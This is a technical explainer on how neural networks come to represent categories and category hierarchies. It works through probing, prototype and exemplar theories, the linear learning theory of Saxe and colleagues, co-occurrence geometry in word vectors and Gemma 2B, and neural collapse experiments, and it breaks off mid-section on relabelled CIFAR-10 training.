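# How deep networks represent categories and category hierarchies, and how to test for them

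## What it would mean for a network to represent a category and a hierarchy

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The things in those examples usually belong to categories, and the categories form hierarchies. A canary, for example, is a bird, and a bird is an animal. A network that learns to label photographs as dogs, cats and horses never receives the label "animal", but something inside it may still come to correspond to animals in general. Researchers have looked for this kind of correspondence in image classifiers, in language models and in small networks built for theory, but they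 have used several quite different definitions of what counts as finding it.

A member (a canary) belongs to a class (bird), which belongs to a broader, superordinate class (animal). Psychologists distinguish a class from its mental representation. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, uses "category" for the set of things in the world and "concept" for the corresponding mental state. The same distinction applies to networks. Canaries are birds regardless of what happens inside a network, and the open question is what inside the network, if anything, corresponds to the class.

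### Layers, directions and probes

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for an input, called activations. A list of 1,000 activations is a vector in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input. A direction in this space assigns a fixed weight to each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the representation's position along that direction. The direction is a feature if this total tracks one property of the input, for example by being high for pictures with fur and low for other pictures. A single unit can also be a feature, because it corresponds to the direction that puts all the weight on one activation.

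To test whether a layer carries information about a property, researchers most often keep the network's weights fixed and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a network f produces a representation f_l(x) of the input x at layer l, and a probe g maps that representation to a property z. A linear probe for "animal" has a direction w and a threshold b, and it outputs "animal" when w · f_l(x) exceeds b. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool and found that classes became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio attribute this to training, which forces the last layer to separate the classes and so indirectly shapes the layers before it.

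A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between the representations of every pair of items, and it requires no extra training. For example, the distance between canary and salmon might be small, and the distance from each to oak large. Psychologists build the same kind of table from people's similarity ratings, or from the items that people confuse, so researchers can compare a human table with a network's.

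In language models, researchers can also measure the unembedding vectors, one for each word or word-piece in the vocabulary. The model condenses the text so far into a final vector, its last hidden state, and scores each possible next word or word-piece by taking the product of that state with the corresponding unembedding vector. It then converts the scores into probabilities. "Canary", "bird" and "animal" therefore have fixed positions in a common space (through their word-pieces, where a word has several), and researchers can compare those positions with a reference hierarchy. The usual reference is WordNet, a hand-built database of English words linked by "is a kind of" relations. A link means that every member of the narrower class is also a member of the broader one, but it does not indicate how similar the members are.

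### Classes with something in common, and classes that are only lists

That omission matters because a broader class can form in two ways. Its members may share properties, as birds share feathers, wings and beaks. Or the class may be a union, "A or B or C", whose members have nothing in common except that somebody grouped them together. Goldstone and colleagues give the example of a class containing peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr. You learn almost nothing else about a thing by learning that it belongs to this class. Some classes that people do use are fairly close to such unions. For example, the things one would carry out of a burning house include children and jewellery, which have little else in common.

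Set inclusion holds as strictly for the list as for the birds, but the difference matters greatly for a network because it can learn from shared properties. If animals look somewhat alike, or appear in similar sentences, a network can place them near one another even if the label "animal" appears nowhere in its data. The items on a bare list share no such properties, so the network would need the label itself, or a task that requires the same output for every item.

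Everyday superordinate classes are closer to lists than one might expect. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to write down the attributes of 120 items, twenty each from furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. In four of the six classes, only one attribute was true of all twenty items, and in the other two, none was. Three of those four attributes didn't help define the class, because they also applied to many things outside it ("you eat it", for fruit). The members of each class were linked by what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, a pattern like AB, BC, CD, DE, in which each item overlaps with some of the others but no element is common to all. The items that people rated as the best examples of a class tended to share the most attributes with the other members.

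A year later Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, measured how much category members share at three levels: the subordinate (kitchen chair), the basic (chair) and the superordinate (furniture). Two hundred students listed attributes, and seven judges corrected the lists. Furniture had no common attributes, while its basic-level categories had an average of 7.0 and its subordinate categories 7.8. For vehicles the figures were 1, 11.7 and 16.8. Most shared attributes therefore appear at the basic level, and the subordinate level adds fewer.

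Living things did not fit the scheme. The experimenters had expected "bird" to behave like "furniture", but it had 14 common attributes, nearly as many as the average of 16.0 for eagle, sparrow and cardinal, so bird was itself the basic level for these students. They left "animal" out of the study because English speakers often use the word to mean "mammal". The basic level also varies between people. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, use subordinate names as often as basic ones and sort objects into subordinate classes just as fast as into basic ones. A finding that a network represents "bird" may therefore carry over poorly to "animal", and even less well to "furniture".

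### Prototypes and stored examples

Psychologists also disagree about what a concept consists of. On the prototype account, a concept is a summary of a class, such as its average member or most common attributes, and a new item belongs to the class whose summary it most resembles. Goldstone and colleagues describe the classic evidence, a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele. Subjects learned to sort patterns of nine dots, each a distorted copy of an original they had not seen. They then sorted the originals more accurately than new distortions, as though they had extracted the originals from the copies.

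Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, showed that a system could behave in this way without a stored summary. In their exemplar account, people judge a new item only by the individual examples they have stored. The evidence for class A is the item's summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored items. The similarity between two items is a product in which each dimension on which they differ contributes a factor s between 0 and 1. An item that differs from one stored member on one dimension and from another on three has a summed similarity of s + s³, whereas an item that differs from each of two members on two dimensions has 2s². If s is 0.5, these sums are 0.625 and 0.5, so a close match and a distant one together count for more than two moderate ones. The advantage of the unseen original also follows, because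 the original is similar to many stored copies and so has a high summed similarity.

This dispute matters for networks because a system may treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and sort new birds correctly, while storing only traces of particular birds. Goldstone and colleagues add a third candidate, that a concept consists of the boundary between one class and its neighbours. They are wary of it because the boundary may be a side effect of competition between those classes and not exist separately in the mind.

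### Five senses of "the network has the category"

Researchers who report that a network represents a class may have any of five claims in mind.

1. **A probe can decode the class.** Some linear probe, trained on a layer's activations, separates animals from everything else.
2. **The members cluster, and the clusters nest.** Animals lie closer to one another than to plants, and within the animals the birds form a tighter group of their own. A dissimilarity matrix is the natural test.
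3. **The class has a feature of its own.** Some direction or unit responds to animals as such, over and above the features for fur, eyes or particular species.
4. **The boundary of the class stretches distances.** Two items on opposite sides of the boundary lie further apart than two equally different items on the same side. Psychologists know the effect in people as categorical perception.
5. **The network uses the class.** Its output depends on the class information, so that an intervention which changes "animal" to "plant" inside the network changes the output in the way one would predict.

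The first four claims do not always hold together. A family resemblance of the form AB, BC, CD, DE can produce a loose cluster with no feature common to all its members, so the second claim can hold without the third. A feature for the class may also be so weak relative to the rest of the representation that it hardly affects the distances. Clusters do not establish that the network stretches distances, because the inputs may already be clustered, and a layer that merely copied them would show the same clusters. Testing for stretching requires pairs of items that differ equally at the input.

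Claims about decoding, clusters, features and boundaries concern the activations at one place in the network, whereas claims about use concern what later layers do with those activations. The first four can therefore all be true when the fifth is false. For example, if all four hold in one layer and we change the next layer's weights to ignore the direction that separates animals from plants, every probe, distance and feature in the first layer stays the same, but the network's output no longer depends on that direction.

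Trained networks also contain information they don't need for their task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy gave every training example the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the network's representations. He concludes that a successful probe shows that the representation correlates with the property, but not whether the network uses the property in its predictions.

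### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Decoding is the weakest of the five claims, and a toy example shows how weak it is. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) use four items in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The two animals can move and the two plants cannot. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. To keep the mathematics tractable, they assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, which in the simplest case gives each item its own independent direction.

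Suppose a layer represents the items exactly this way. One probe then separates animals from plants, and another separates canary and oak from salmon and rose, an arbitrary grouping.

| Item | Representation | Animal probe, weights (1, 1, −1, −1) | Arbitrary probe, weights (1, −1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Salmon | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| Oak | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | +1 |
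| Rose | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

Both probes classify every item correctly, with the same margin. More generally, if the representations of n items are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear probe can be found for any division of the items into two groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, or seven for four items and more than 500 million for thirty. A layer with thousands of dimensions can easily hold thirty linearly independent vectors. In the four-item example, every pair of items is √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the dissimilarity matrix shows no clusters.

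Now let the layer represent each item by its properties, in the order move, fly, swim, bark, petals. Canary becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), salmon (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), oak (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and rose (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The two animals still lie 1.41 apart, and so do the two plants, but every animal now lies √3, or about 1.73, from every plant. The widest gap that a probe can open between animals and plants grows from 1 to 1.41. For the arbitrary grouping it stays at 1. A probe can still decode both without a single error, so accuracy on these four items would not reveal that anything had changed. (In the model of Saxe and colleagues, training does produce an animal-plant axis in the hidden layer, and it does so before the finer distinctions appear.)

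The two layers do differ on items the probe was not trained on. A probe fitted only to canary and oak, with its threshold halfway between them, assigns any other item to whichever of the two is nearer. In the property layer, it correctly groups salmon with canary and rose with oak. In the layer of independent directions, salmon and rose are each equally far from canary and oak, so the probe cannot classify them. The arbitrary grouping fails in the property layer, where a probe fitted to canary and rose puts salmon with canary and oak with rose, the reverse of what the grouping requires. Success on held-out members is therefore much better evidence than success on training members. Control tasks with scrambled labels also guard against reading too much into training success.

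Even so, the property layer has no entry for "animal". If we add an adult coral, an animal that stays fixed to its reef, and give it one property of its own, it lies closer to oak (1.41) than to canary (1.73). The probe that correctly classified salmon and rose misclassifies the coral as a plant.

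## Theories of why broad classes form first

The network of Saxe and colleagues learns to separate animals from plants before it makes finer distinctions, although nobody programs it to do so. The order follows from which properties the items share and from how training corrects errors in a network with two layers of weights. Two later theories derive a similar order, one from how often words appear near each other in text and the other from how a memory retrieves its stored examples. The three theories agree less closely than it may seem, because "first" means something different in each.

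### Modes and their learning curves

The network predicts an item's properties. An input vector x identifies the item, a weight matrix W₁ turns it into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns that into a prediction ŷ = W₂h. After each example, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared error. The network is linear, meaning its units only add up weighted inputs. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would therefore make the same predictions, but using two matrices changes the course of learning.

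The four-item example needs two more properties to show this. Suppose all four items also grow and the plants have roots, while each item keeps its one private property. Every item then has three properties, of which it shares two with its sibling and one with each item in the other branch.

| Properties in common | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
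| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If learning is slow and the inputs are uncorrelated, training depends only on the table of correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode has a pattern over the items (v), a pattern over the properties (u) and a strength (s, the singular value), and the table is the sum of s·u·vᵀ over all modes. The item patterns are the eigenvectors of the overlap table above, so multiplying one of them by the overlap table only rescales it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and s is its square root, apart from a constant common to all modes.

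Multiplying the table by the pattern with +1 for animals and −1 for plants gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the canary, 3 for the salmon, and −3 for each plant. The result is three times the pattern, so the pattern's eigenvalue is 3 and s is √3, or about 1.73. The pattern with +1 for every item has eigenvalue 7. The patterns that contrast canary with salmon and oak with rose each have eigenvalue 3 − 2 = 1.

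Now follow a single mode through training. W₁ carries it with some strength c and W₂ with some strength d, so the whole network expresses it with strength a = cd, and the remaining error is s − a. The correction to each matrix is this error multiplied by the mode's strength in the other matrix:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If both strengths start out small and equal, the two equations combine into

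τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a mode's strength a is tiny, it hardly grows, however large its error, because the small weights in each matrix shrink the correction to the other. Early growth is exponential, at a rate proportional to s, and levels off as a approaches s, so the learning curve is S-shaped. A mode takes roughly (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value s, so learning time is proportional to 1/s, apart from the logarithm.

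With a single weight matrix, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, with no factor in front of s − b. Every mode therefore covers the same fraction of the distance to its final strength in the same time, whatever its singular value. The table below gives the time, in units of τ, at which each mode reaches half its final strength. Each mode starts at 0.0001, a value Saxe and colleagues also use in a simulation.

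| Mode | Eigenvalue | s | Half-way, two layers | Half-way, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all items | 7 | 2.65 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Animals against plants | 3 | 1.73 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

At time 3.5τ, the two-layer network has learned 91 per cent of the animal-plant mode and 10 per cent of the canary-salmon mode. For a while, it distinguishes animals from plants but very little within either group. This pattern is called progressive differentiation. Smaller initial weights make the stages sharper because each mode's rise takes up a smaller share of the total training time, approaching zero as the initial weights do.

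### The hidden layer during training

The hidden representation of an item has one coordinate per mode, equal to √a times the item's entry in v (scaled to unit length), so we can calculate the distance between any two items at any point in training. At 3.5τ, the canary and the salmon are 0.44 apart, while an animal and a plant are 1.30 apart, nearly three times as far. When training ends, the distances are 1.41 and 1.65. The broad clusters are much more distinct partway through training than at the end, because the private properties push siblings apart. The inputs were all equally far apart, so the network has also stretched distances across the animal–plant boundary, although it never received either label.

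In this model, the class has a direction in the hidden layer but usually no unit of its own, because the solution determines the hidden representation only up to an arbitrary rotation. In the simulations, each unit responds to a mixture of modes. The direction contrasts animals with plants, but doesn't distinguish animals from everything else a larger network might represent.

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along such a direction, and the matching property pattern u serves as a prototype. An item is typical if its properties fit the prototype, and the prototype is an average of all the items' properties, weighted by how typical each item is. The network learns both together, so nobody has to decide beforehand which items belong to the class or which properties matter for it. In the four-item example, the two animals are equally typical because the data treat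 them symmetrically.

Learning in stages also produces temporary errors. The final prediction for "the salmon can fly" is 0, the sum of three contributions: +0.25 from the mode common to all items, +0.25 from the animal-plant mode, and −0.5 from the canary-salmon mode. The two-layer network learns the negative contribution last, so its prediction first climbs to about 0.43, as though the salmon were an average animal, and then falls back. A one-layer network learns all three contributions at the same pace and doesn't make this error. Saxe and colleagues compare the error with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which children can't have picked up from direct experience.

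The way the network generalizes a new fact also changes during training. If we train it that the canary has some new property, adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, it extends the property to any other item in proportion to how much that item's hidden representation overlaps with the canary's. At 3.5τ, the salmon receives the property with a strength of 0.91 and the oak with 0.24. By the end of training, these figures fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Children's inferences narrow with age in a similar way. The broad grouping thus affects what the network outputs about individual members, which is relevant to the claim that a network uses a class.

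None of this depends on having only four items. For larger trees, Saxe and colleagues generate each property by giving it a random value at the root and letting it flip, with a small probability, along every branch on the way down. If P is the number of items, M_k the number of nodes at level k, and Δ_k the gain in overlap when two items' closest common ancestor moves from level k − 1 to level k, the eigenvalue for distinctions at level l is

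λ_l = P(Δ_l/M_l + Δ_(l+1)/M_(l+1) + …), continuing down to the leaves.

(The supplement to their paper misprints an index in this sum.) In the four-item example, each Δ is 1 and the levels have 1, 2 and 4 nodes, which gives 7, 3 and 1 as before. The formula also shows why broad distinctions are learned first. If closer relatives overlap more, every Δ is positive, and the sum for a broad distinction contains every term in the sum for a narrower one, plus its own. When the tree branches widely, learning time at level l grows roughly as √(M_l/Δ_l), so if the Δs are similar, each further level takes longer by a constant factor.

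### Category coherence, and when a narrower class wins

Some classes are easier to learn than others. Saxe and colleagues contrast dogs with the things that are red and cannot swim, a class that is just as well defined but that nobody bothers to name. They give a formula for the difference in a simple case. A class of K_o items and K_f properties sits in an environment of N_o items and N_f properties. Inside the class, an item has a property with probability p; everywhere else the probability is q. The coherence of the class is

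C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

In the limit of a large environment, the network does not learn the class at all if C is 1 or less, and above 1 it learns the class better as C rises. In an environment of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the term in square brackets equal to 1, a class of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26. Saxe and colleagues describe such a class as easy to learn, which seems generous. By the formula in their supplement, the squared overlap between the learned property pattern and the true one would be about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the network would have detected the class, but the pattern it learned would still be mostly noise.

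For hierarchies, they define coherence as the singular value of the corresponding mode, so by definition the network learns more coherent distinctions sooner. People tend to name things at the basic level, but in the branching trees above the network always learns the broadest distinction first. This leaves open whether it can ever learn a narrower one first.

A lower level can have a larger eigenvalue than the superordinate one, but only under a demanding condition: members of different lower-level classes within the same superordinate class must resemble each other less than they resemble things outside it. The eigenvalue for a class is the total overlap of any member with its own class, including itself, minus its total overlap with one sibling class. For animals this is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, and for the canary as a class of one it is 3 − 2 = 1. Write r for an item's overlap with itself,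 q₁ for its overlap with its sibling and q₀ for its overlap with an item in the other branch. The branch then has eigenvalue r + q₁ − 2q₀ and the single item has r − q₁, so the single item's eigenvalue is larger only if q₁ is smaller than q₀. The same comparison holds between neighbouring levels of any regularly branching tree.

Saxe and colleagues show how this could happen if basic-level classes have opposite properties, so that their similarity is negative while items from different superordinate classes are unrelated. Natural categories may not look like this. Rosch and colleagues found no attributes common to all furniture, but even if chairs, tables and lamps were no more similar to each other than to things that aren't furniture, the basic and superordinate classes would only be learned at the same time. If chairs, tables and lamps share a family resemblance, the superordinate class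 is still learned first. Naming also depends on other factors, such as how often people hear each word. The theory does not cover training on labels from a chosen level, which other researchers have tested directly.

Coherence also depends on the whole environment. Saxe and colleagues add one property, such as bright colouring, to the canary and the rose. In the overlap table, the animal-plant eigenvalue stays at 3, but the finer distinctions become bright against dull, with an eigenvalue of 1.84, and canary and oak against salmon and rose, with an eigenvalue of 1. The salmon is now grouped differently, although its own properties are the same.

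### What the linear theory leaves out

The exact solutions require a linear network, uncorrelated inputs, slow learning, and initial weights that are small and balanced between the layers. The condition on the initial weights matters because many pairs of matrices W₁ and W₂ produce the same predictions. One pair gives each of the four items its own independent hidden direction and represents the shared structure only in W₂. With that pair, the network would still predict every property perfectly, but its hidden layer would contain no animal cluster. Training from small weights avoids this solution because it finds the smallest weights that produce the correct predictions, and two networks that start this way end up with nearly identical dissimilarity matrices. When Saxe and colleagues started from large random weights, the networks learned the same task with hidden layers that differed in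 their similarity structure, so the task alone does not guarantee a hierarchy in the hidden layer. The exact solutions also don't apply to a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins, such as a pretrained model that is being fine-tuned.

The evidence that the linear theory extends to nonlinear networks is that it closely reproduces the order in which one such network learned categories. In an earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland, a nonlinear network trained on the properties of living things first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. This match is good reason to think the same mechanism is at work, but it does not prove that the mechanism governs modern networks with many nonlinear layers.

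Real domains also contain distinctions that cut across the tree, such as male versus female, and in the theory these have their own modes. The theory has no built-in bias toward hierarchies. Data that lie on a ring or a grid produce wave-like modes instead, and the network learns whatever structure has the largest singular values.

### Word co-occurrence and the WordNet tree

Language models learn mostly from running text, not from tables of items and their properties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) replaces the overlap of properties with how often two words appear near each other. The theory applies directly to word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on its neighbours in text.

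Let P_i be the probability of word i and P_ij the probability that i and j appear within the same short window. The theory uses the quantity

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

which is positive when the words meet more often than chance would predict and always lies between −2 and 2. Earlier work by Karkada and colleagues showed that word2vec-style training approximately finds vectors whose inner products match M. The coordinates of each word are then its entries in the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Saxe's hidden layer had the same form.

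Nava and Wyart make two assumptions about language. First, after correction for word frequency, M_ij is a function f of the number of steps between the two words in the WordNet tree, apart from random fluctuations that the theory ignores. Second, f is positive and decreases with distance. They checked this on English Wikipedia, where the average value of M falls roughly exponentially with distance. It also falls when they compare only pairs whose closest common ancestor lies at the same depth, so the effect is not merely due to close pairs having more specific ancestors.

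The theorems concern a complete binary tree that includes the class names themselves as words, and an appendix extends the approach to other regular trees. Theorem 1 shows that each eigenvector can be chosen to be either a depth mode or a split mode. A depth mode gives the same value to all words at the same depth. A split mode belongs to one branching point, is zero outside the subtree below it, and takes opposite values on the two sides of the split. This follows from the tree's symmetry. Suppose we give +1 to "bird" and −1 to "fish". Every word outside the bird and fish branches is equally far from both, so their contributions to it cancel, and multiplying by M keeps the pattern within its subtree.

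Theorem 2 puts the modes in order:

1. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth mode in which every word has a positive value.
2. The leading split mode at each branching point gives all the words on one side the same sign.
3. The eigenvalues for a taller subtree interlace with those for a subtree one level shorter: the largest for the taller one is at least as large as the largest for the shorter one, which is at least as large as the second for the taller one, and so on.
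4. As a result, the leading split eigenvalue never increases from the root down to the leaves.

The proof of the ordering uses the fact that, when written in terms of split modes, the matrix for a small subtree is the upper-left corner of the matrix for a larger one. Enlarging a symmetric matrix in this way can never lower its largest eigenvalue.

### The organism tree, worked through

An example hierarchy has seven words, with "organism" at the root, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Nava and Wyart fit the curve f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d) to their Wikipedia counts, where d is the number of steps between two words in a hierarchy. The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, and 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014 for words one, two, three and four steps apart.

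The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has eigenvalue f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, as does the contrast between "flower" and "tree". The split at the root involves words at two levels, so its eigenvalues come from a two-by-two matrix. The diagonal entries are f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 for "plant" against "animal" and f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) = 2.11 for the four leaves. The off-diagonal entries, which link the two levels, are both √2(f(1) − f(3)) = 0.74. The matrix has eigenvalues 2.71 and 1.20. A similar calculation for the depth modes gives the remaining eigenvalues.

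| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Leading depth mode, all words positive | 3.47 |
| Leading root split, plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Second depth mode | 1.73 |
| Second root split | 1.20 |
| Third depth mode | 1.06 |

The leading root split assigns about 0.45 to "plant", 0.39 each to "flower" and "tree", 0 to "organism", and the matching negative values to the animal side. A class name and its members therefore have the same sign along this direction.

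The example also shows how the two theories relate. If we keep only the four leaves, the root split has an eigenvalue of 2.11 and the lower splits 1.80. The root split has the larger eigenvalue because f(2) is larger than f(4), meaning that siblings are more similar than items from different branches. This is the same condition we found for Saxe's network. Adding the class names raises the root split's eigenvalue to 2.71 and leaves those of the lower splits unchanged. With the names included, the ordering in part 4 of the theorem would hold even if f did not decrease, since "plant" against "animal" is as strong a contrast as "bird" against "fish". The decrease in f ensures that the leading mode puts "bird" on the same side as "animal".

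"First" here refers to the size of an eigenvalue. The root split accounts for more of the variation among the word vectors than finer splits do, and it is preserved even if the vectors have few dimensions. The theorems don't involve time. But if one fits the vectors by gradient descent on the squared difference from M, starting from small values, each mode follows an S-shaped curve like the ones above, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the broad splits would also appear earlier in training.

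### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

A single tree could be a lucky choice, so Nava and Wyart sampled complete binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They built word2vec-style vectors from the Wikipedia counts and also took the unembedding vectors of Google's open language model Gemma 2B. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the actual inner products with the space predicted by the fitted curve. They compared spaces rather than individual eigenvectors because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, such as those for the two lower splits above, are not unique. Their score is 1 if the two spaces coincide and averages k/15 for a random space.

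Both kinds of vectors scored well above a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also scored above a stricter baseline that kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions within the tree. The stricter comparison is more informative because any 15 related words might differ from random words, while this comparison shows that each word's place in the hierarchy mattered. The result held when the researchers replaced the exponential curve with a power-law curve. With trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most of them again scored above the stricter baseline. The fitted model also approximately reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues reported between the vectors of broader and narrower concepts.

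These results call for caution because WordNet is irregular, and the exact theorems fail for trees whose branches differ in size or shape. Nava and Wyart also excluded words whose sense was ambiguous. Real co-occurrence counts scatter around the average curve, which matters more when the gaps between eigenvalues are small. In the organism tree, a gap of 0.91 separates the root split from the modes below it, but a gap of only 0.07 separates the lower splits from the second depth mode, so a little noise would mix the lower splits with that mode. The prediction of the broad distinction is therefore more robust than the predictions of finer ones.

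The larger gap is that Nava and Wyart have no theory of how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns its unembedding vectors. They show that the vectors have the geometry that word counts alone would produce. Activations in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model aligned with this geometry much more weakly, though still above the baselines. This test used isolated words as prompts and a single layer per model, so it may understate what those layers contain. For now, the co-occurrence account fits the unembedding vectors much better than the hidden layers, where a model would have to begin any use of a class.

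### Stored examples and competition

Exemplar theories, such as that of Medin and Schaffer, seem to have more trouble with hierarchies, because a memory that contains only individual dogs, cats and birds has no entry for "animal". Ralston and Sloutsky argue in *Retrieval of Hierarchically-Organized Concepts in a Recurrent Memory System* that a broad class can appear during retrieval.

Their memory stores example vectors as the rows of a matrix M (unrelated to the co-occurrence matrix above). A cue x is compared with every row, and the comparisons become weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the rows then replaces the cue, and the process repeats until the result stops changing:

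x_new = softmax(β x Mᵀ) M.

The softmax function turns similarities into weights, and β controls how strongly those weights favor the most similar stored examples. The memory retrieves an average of many examples when β is low and the single most similar example when β is high.

For the four items and seven properties from before, every cue retrieves the average of all four items when β is below 1.33. Between 1.33 and about 2.12, "canary" and "salmon" both retrieve a point close to the average of the two animals, and the plant cues retrieve the average of the plants. Above 2.12, the retrieved vector moves closer to the cued item as β increases. The first threshold is the number of items (4) divided by the animal-plant eigenvalue (3), so the structure that made the animal-plant mode grow early in Saxe's network also makes it appear first here as competition increases.

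Ralston and Sloutsky ran the model on 60 artificial items in three broad clusters, each made up of two narrower ones, and stored ten noisy copies of every item. With little noise, the memory recovered both levels perfectly at suitable values of β. With more noise, it could still retrieve the broad clusters but not the narrower ones. They then used pretrained vectors for 60 words in three groups: emotions (positive and negative), countries (European and Asian) and foods (breakfast and dinner). The memory recovered the three broad groups perfectly. For the narrower groups, it scored 0.93 with GloVe vectors and 0.85 with word2vec vectors, where 1 is a perfect match.

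The researchers obtained these scores after reweighting the dimensions of the word vectors, because the raw vectors showed very little hierarchical structure. The reweighting was designed to bring together words from the same narrow group and push all other pairs apart, so it used the narrow labels but not the broad ones. The weak structure in the raw vectors does not contradict Nava and Wyart, who tested for alignment above chance, because a hierarchy can be detectable in word vectors and still make up a small part of them. The model also does not learn its stored examples, so its broad-to-narrow order appears as the retrieval settings change. It shows that a system can produce an "animal" average on demand without keeping a permanent feature for animals, but not whether trained networks do anything similar.

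### Photographs with narrow labels

An image classifier that learns only "dog", "cat" and "horse" fits none of these accounts exactly. Each class has its own label, so the targets share no properties. In Saxe's theory, with such targets and uncorrelated inputs, every item overlaps only with itself, all the singular values are equal, and the network learns no distinction before any other. Any broader "animal" class would have to come from similarities between the photographs.

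A small change to the four-item example shows the possible effect of those similarities. The input now contains the seven properties, and the network predicts only the item's name. The modes and their singular values stay the same, but the learning equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − s²a). The two-layer network now reaches the half-way point at 1.6τ for the mode common to all items, 2.5τ for animals against plants, and 4.6τ for the single items. It therefore still learns the broad distinction before the narrow ones, even though the labels contain no information about it.

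In this version, however, a one-layer network also learns the broad class first. Its equation is τ db/dt = s − s²b, and its half-way points are 0.10τ, 0.23τ and 0.69τ. With uncorrelated inputs, only the deeper network learned in stages. When the inputs share properties, their overlap is enough to put the broad class first, so a broad-to-narrow order in an image classifier is then not evidence that depth caused it.

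## Training experiments that change the level of the labels

In an ordinary image dataset, images with the same label mostly look alike. If a trained network groups dogs together, the cause could be either their shared label or their resemblance. Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels and keeping the same images. They can give one label to things that look nothing alike, or split things of the same kind between two labels, and then check whether the network's representations group the images by label or by appearance.

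### Neural collapse

There is some reason to expect the labels to win. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a regularity in image classifiers called neural collapse. It appears in the last hidden layer when training continues after the network already labels every training image correctly. The representations of all training images with the same label then converge to nearly one point. The usual measure is

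NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance of the images around the mean for their own label, Σ_B is the covariance of those means around the overall mean, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the spread within each label becomes negligible beside the distances between labels.

The means also become equally far apart. Measured from their common centre, they have the same length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). With the labels dog, cat, horse and truck, every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so dog is no nearer to cat than to truck. A fully collapsed layer would therefore have no animal cluster. (A probe could still separate the three animals from the truck, as it could any other grouping of the four.)

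Several groups have proved that collapse occurs in a simplified model where training can place each image's last-layer representation anywhere. That model leaves out the images themselves, so the proofs don't establish whether a real network preserves similarities between images.

### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They paired the classes by their numbering, regardless of meaning. They then trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels until it converged, and confirmed by the usual measures that its last layer had collapsed into five clusters.

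Next they calculated the average squared distance between the representations of each pair of original classes. Dogs lay closer to other dogs than to airplanes, although the distances would have been equal if only the labels had mattered. This grouping by original class appeared earlier in training than the grouping by label and was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images.

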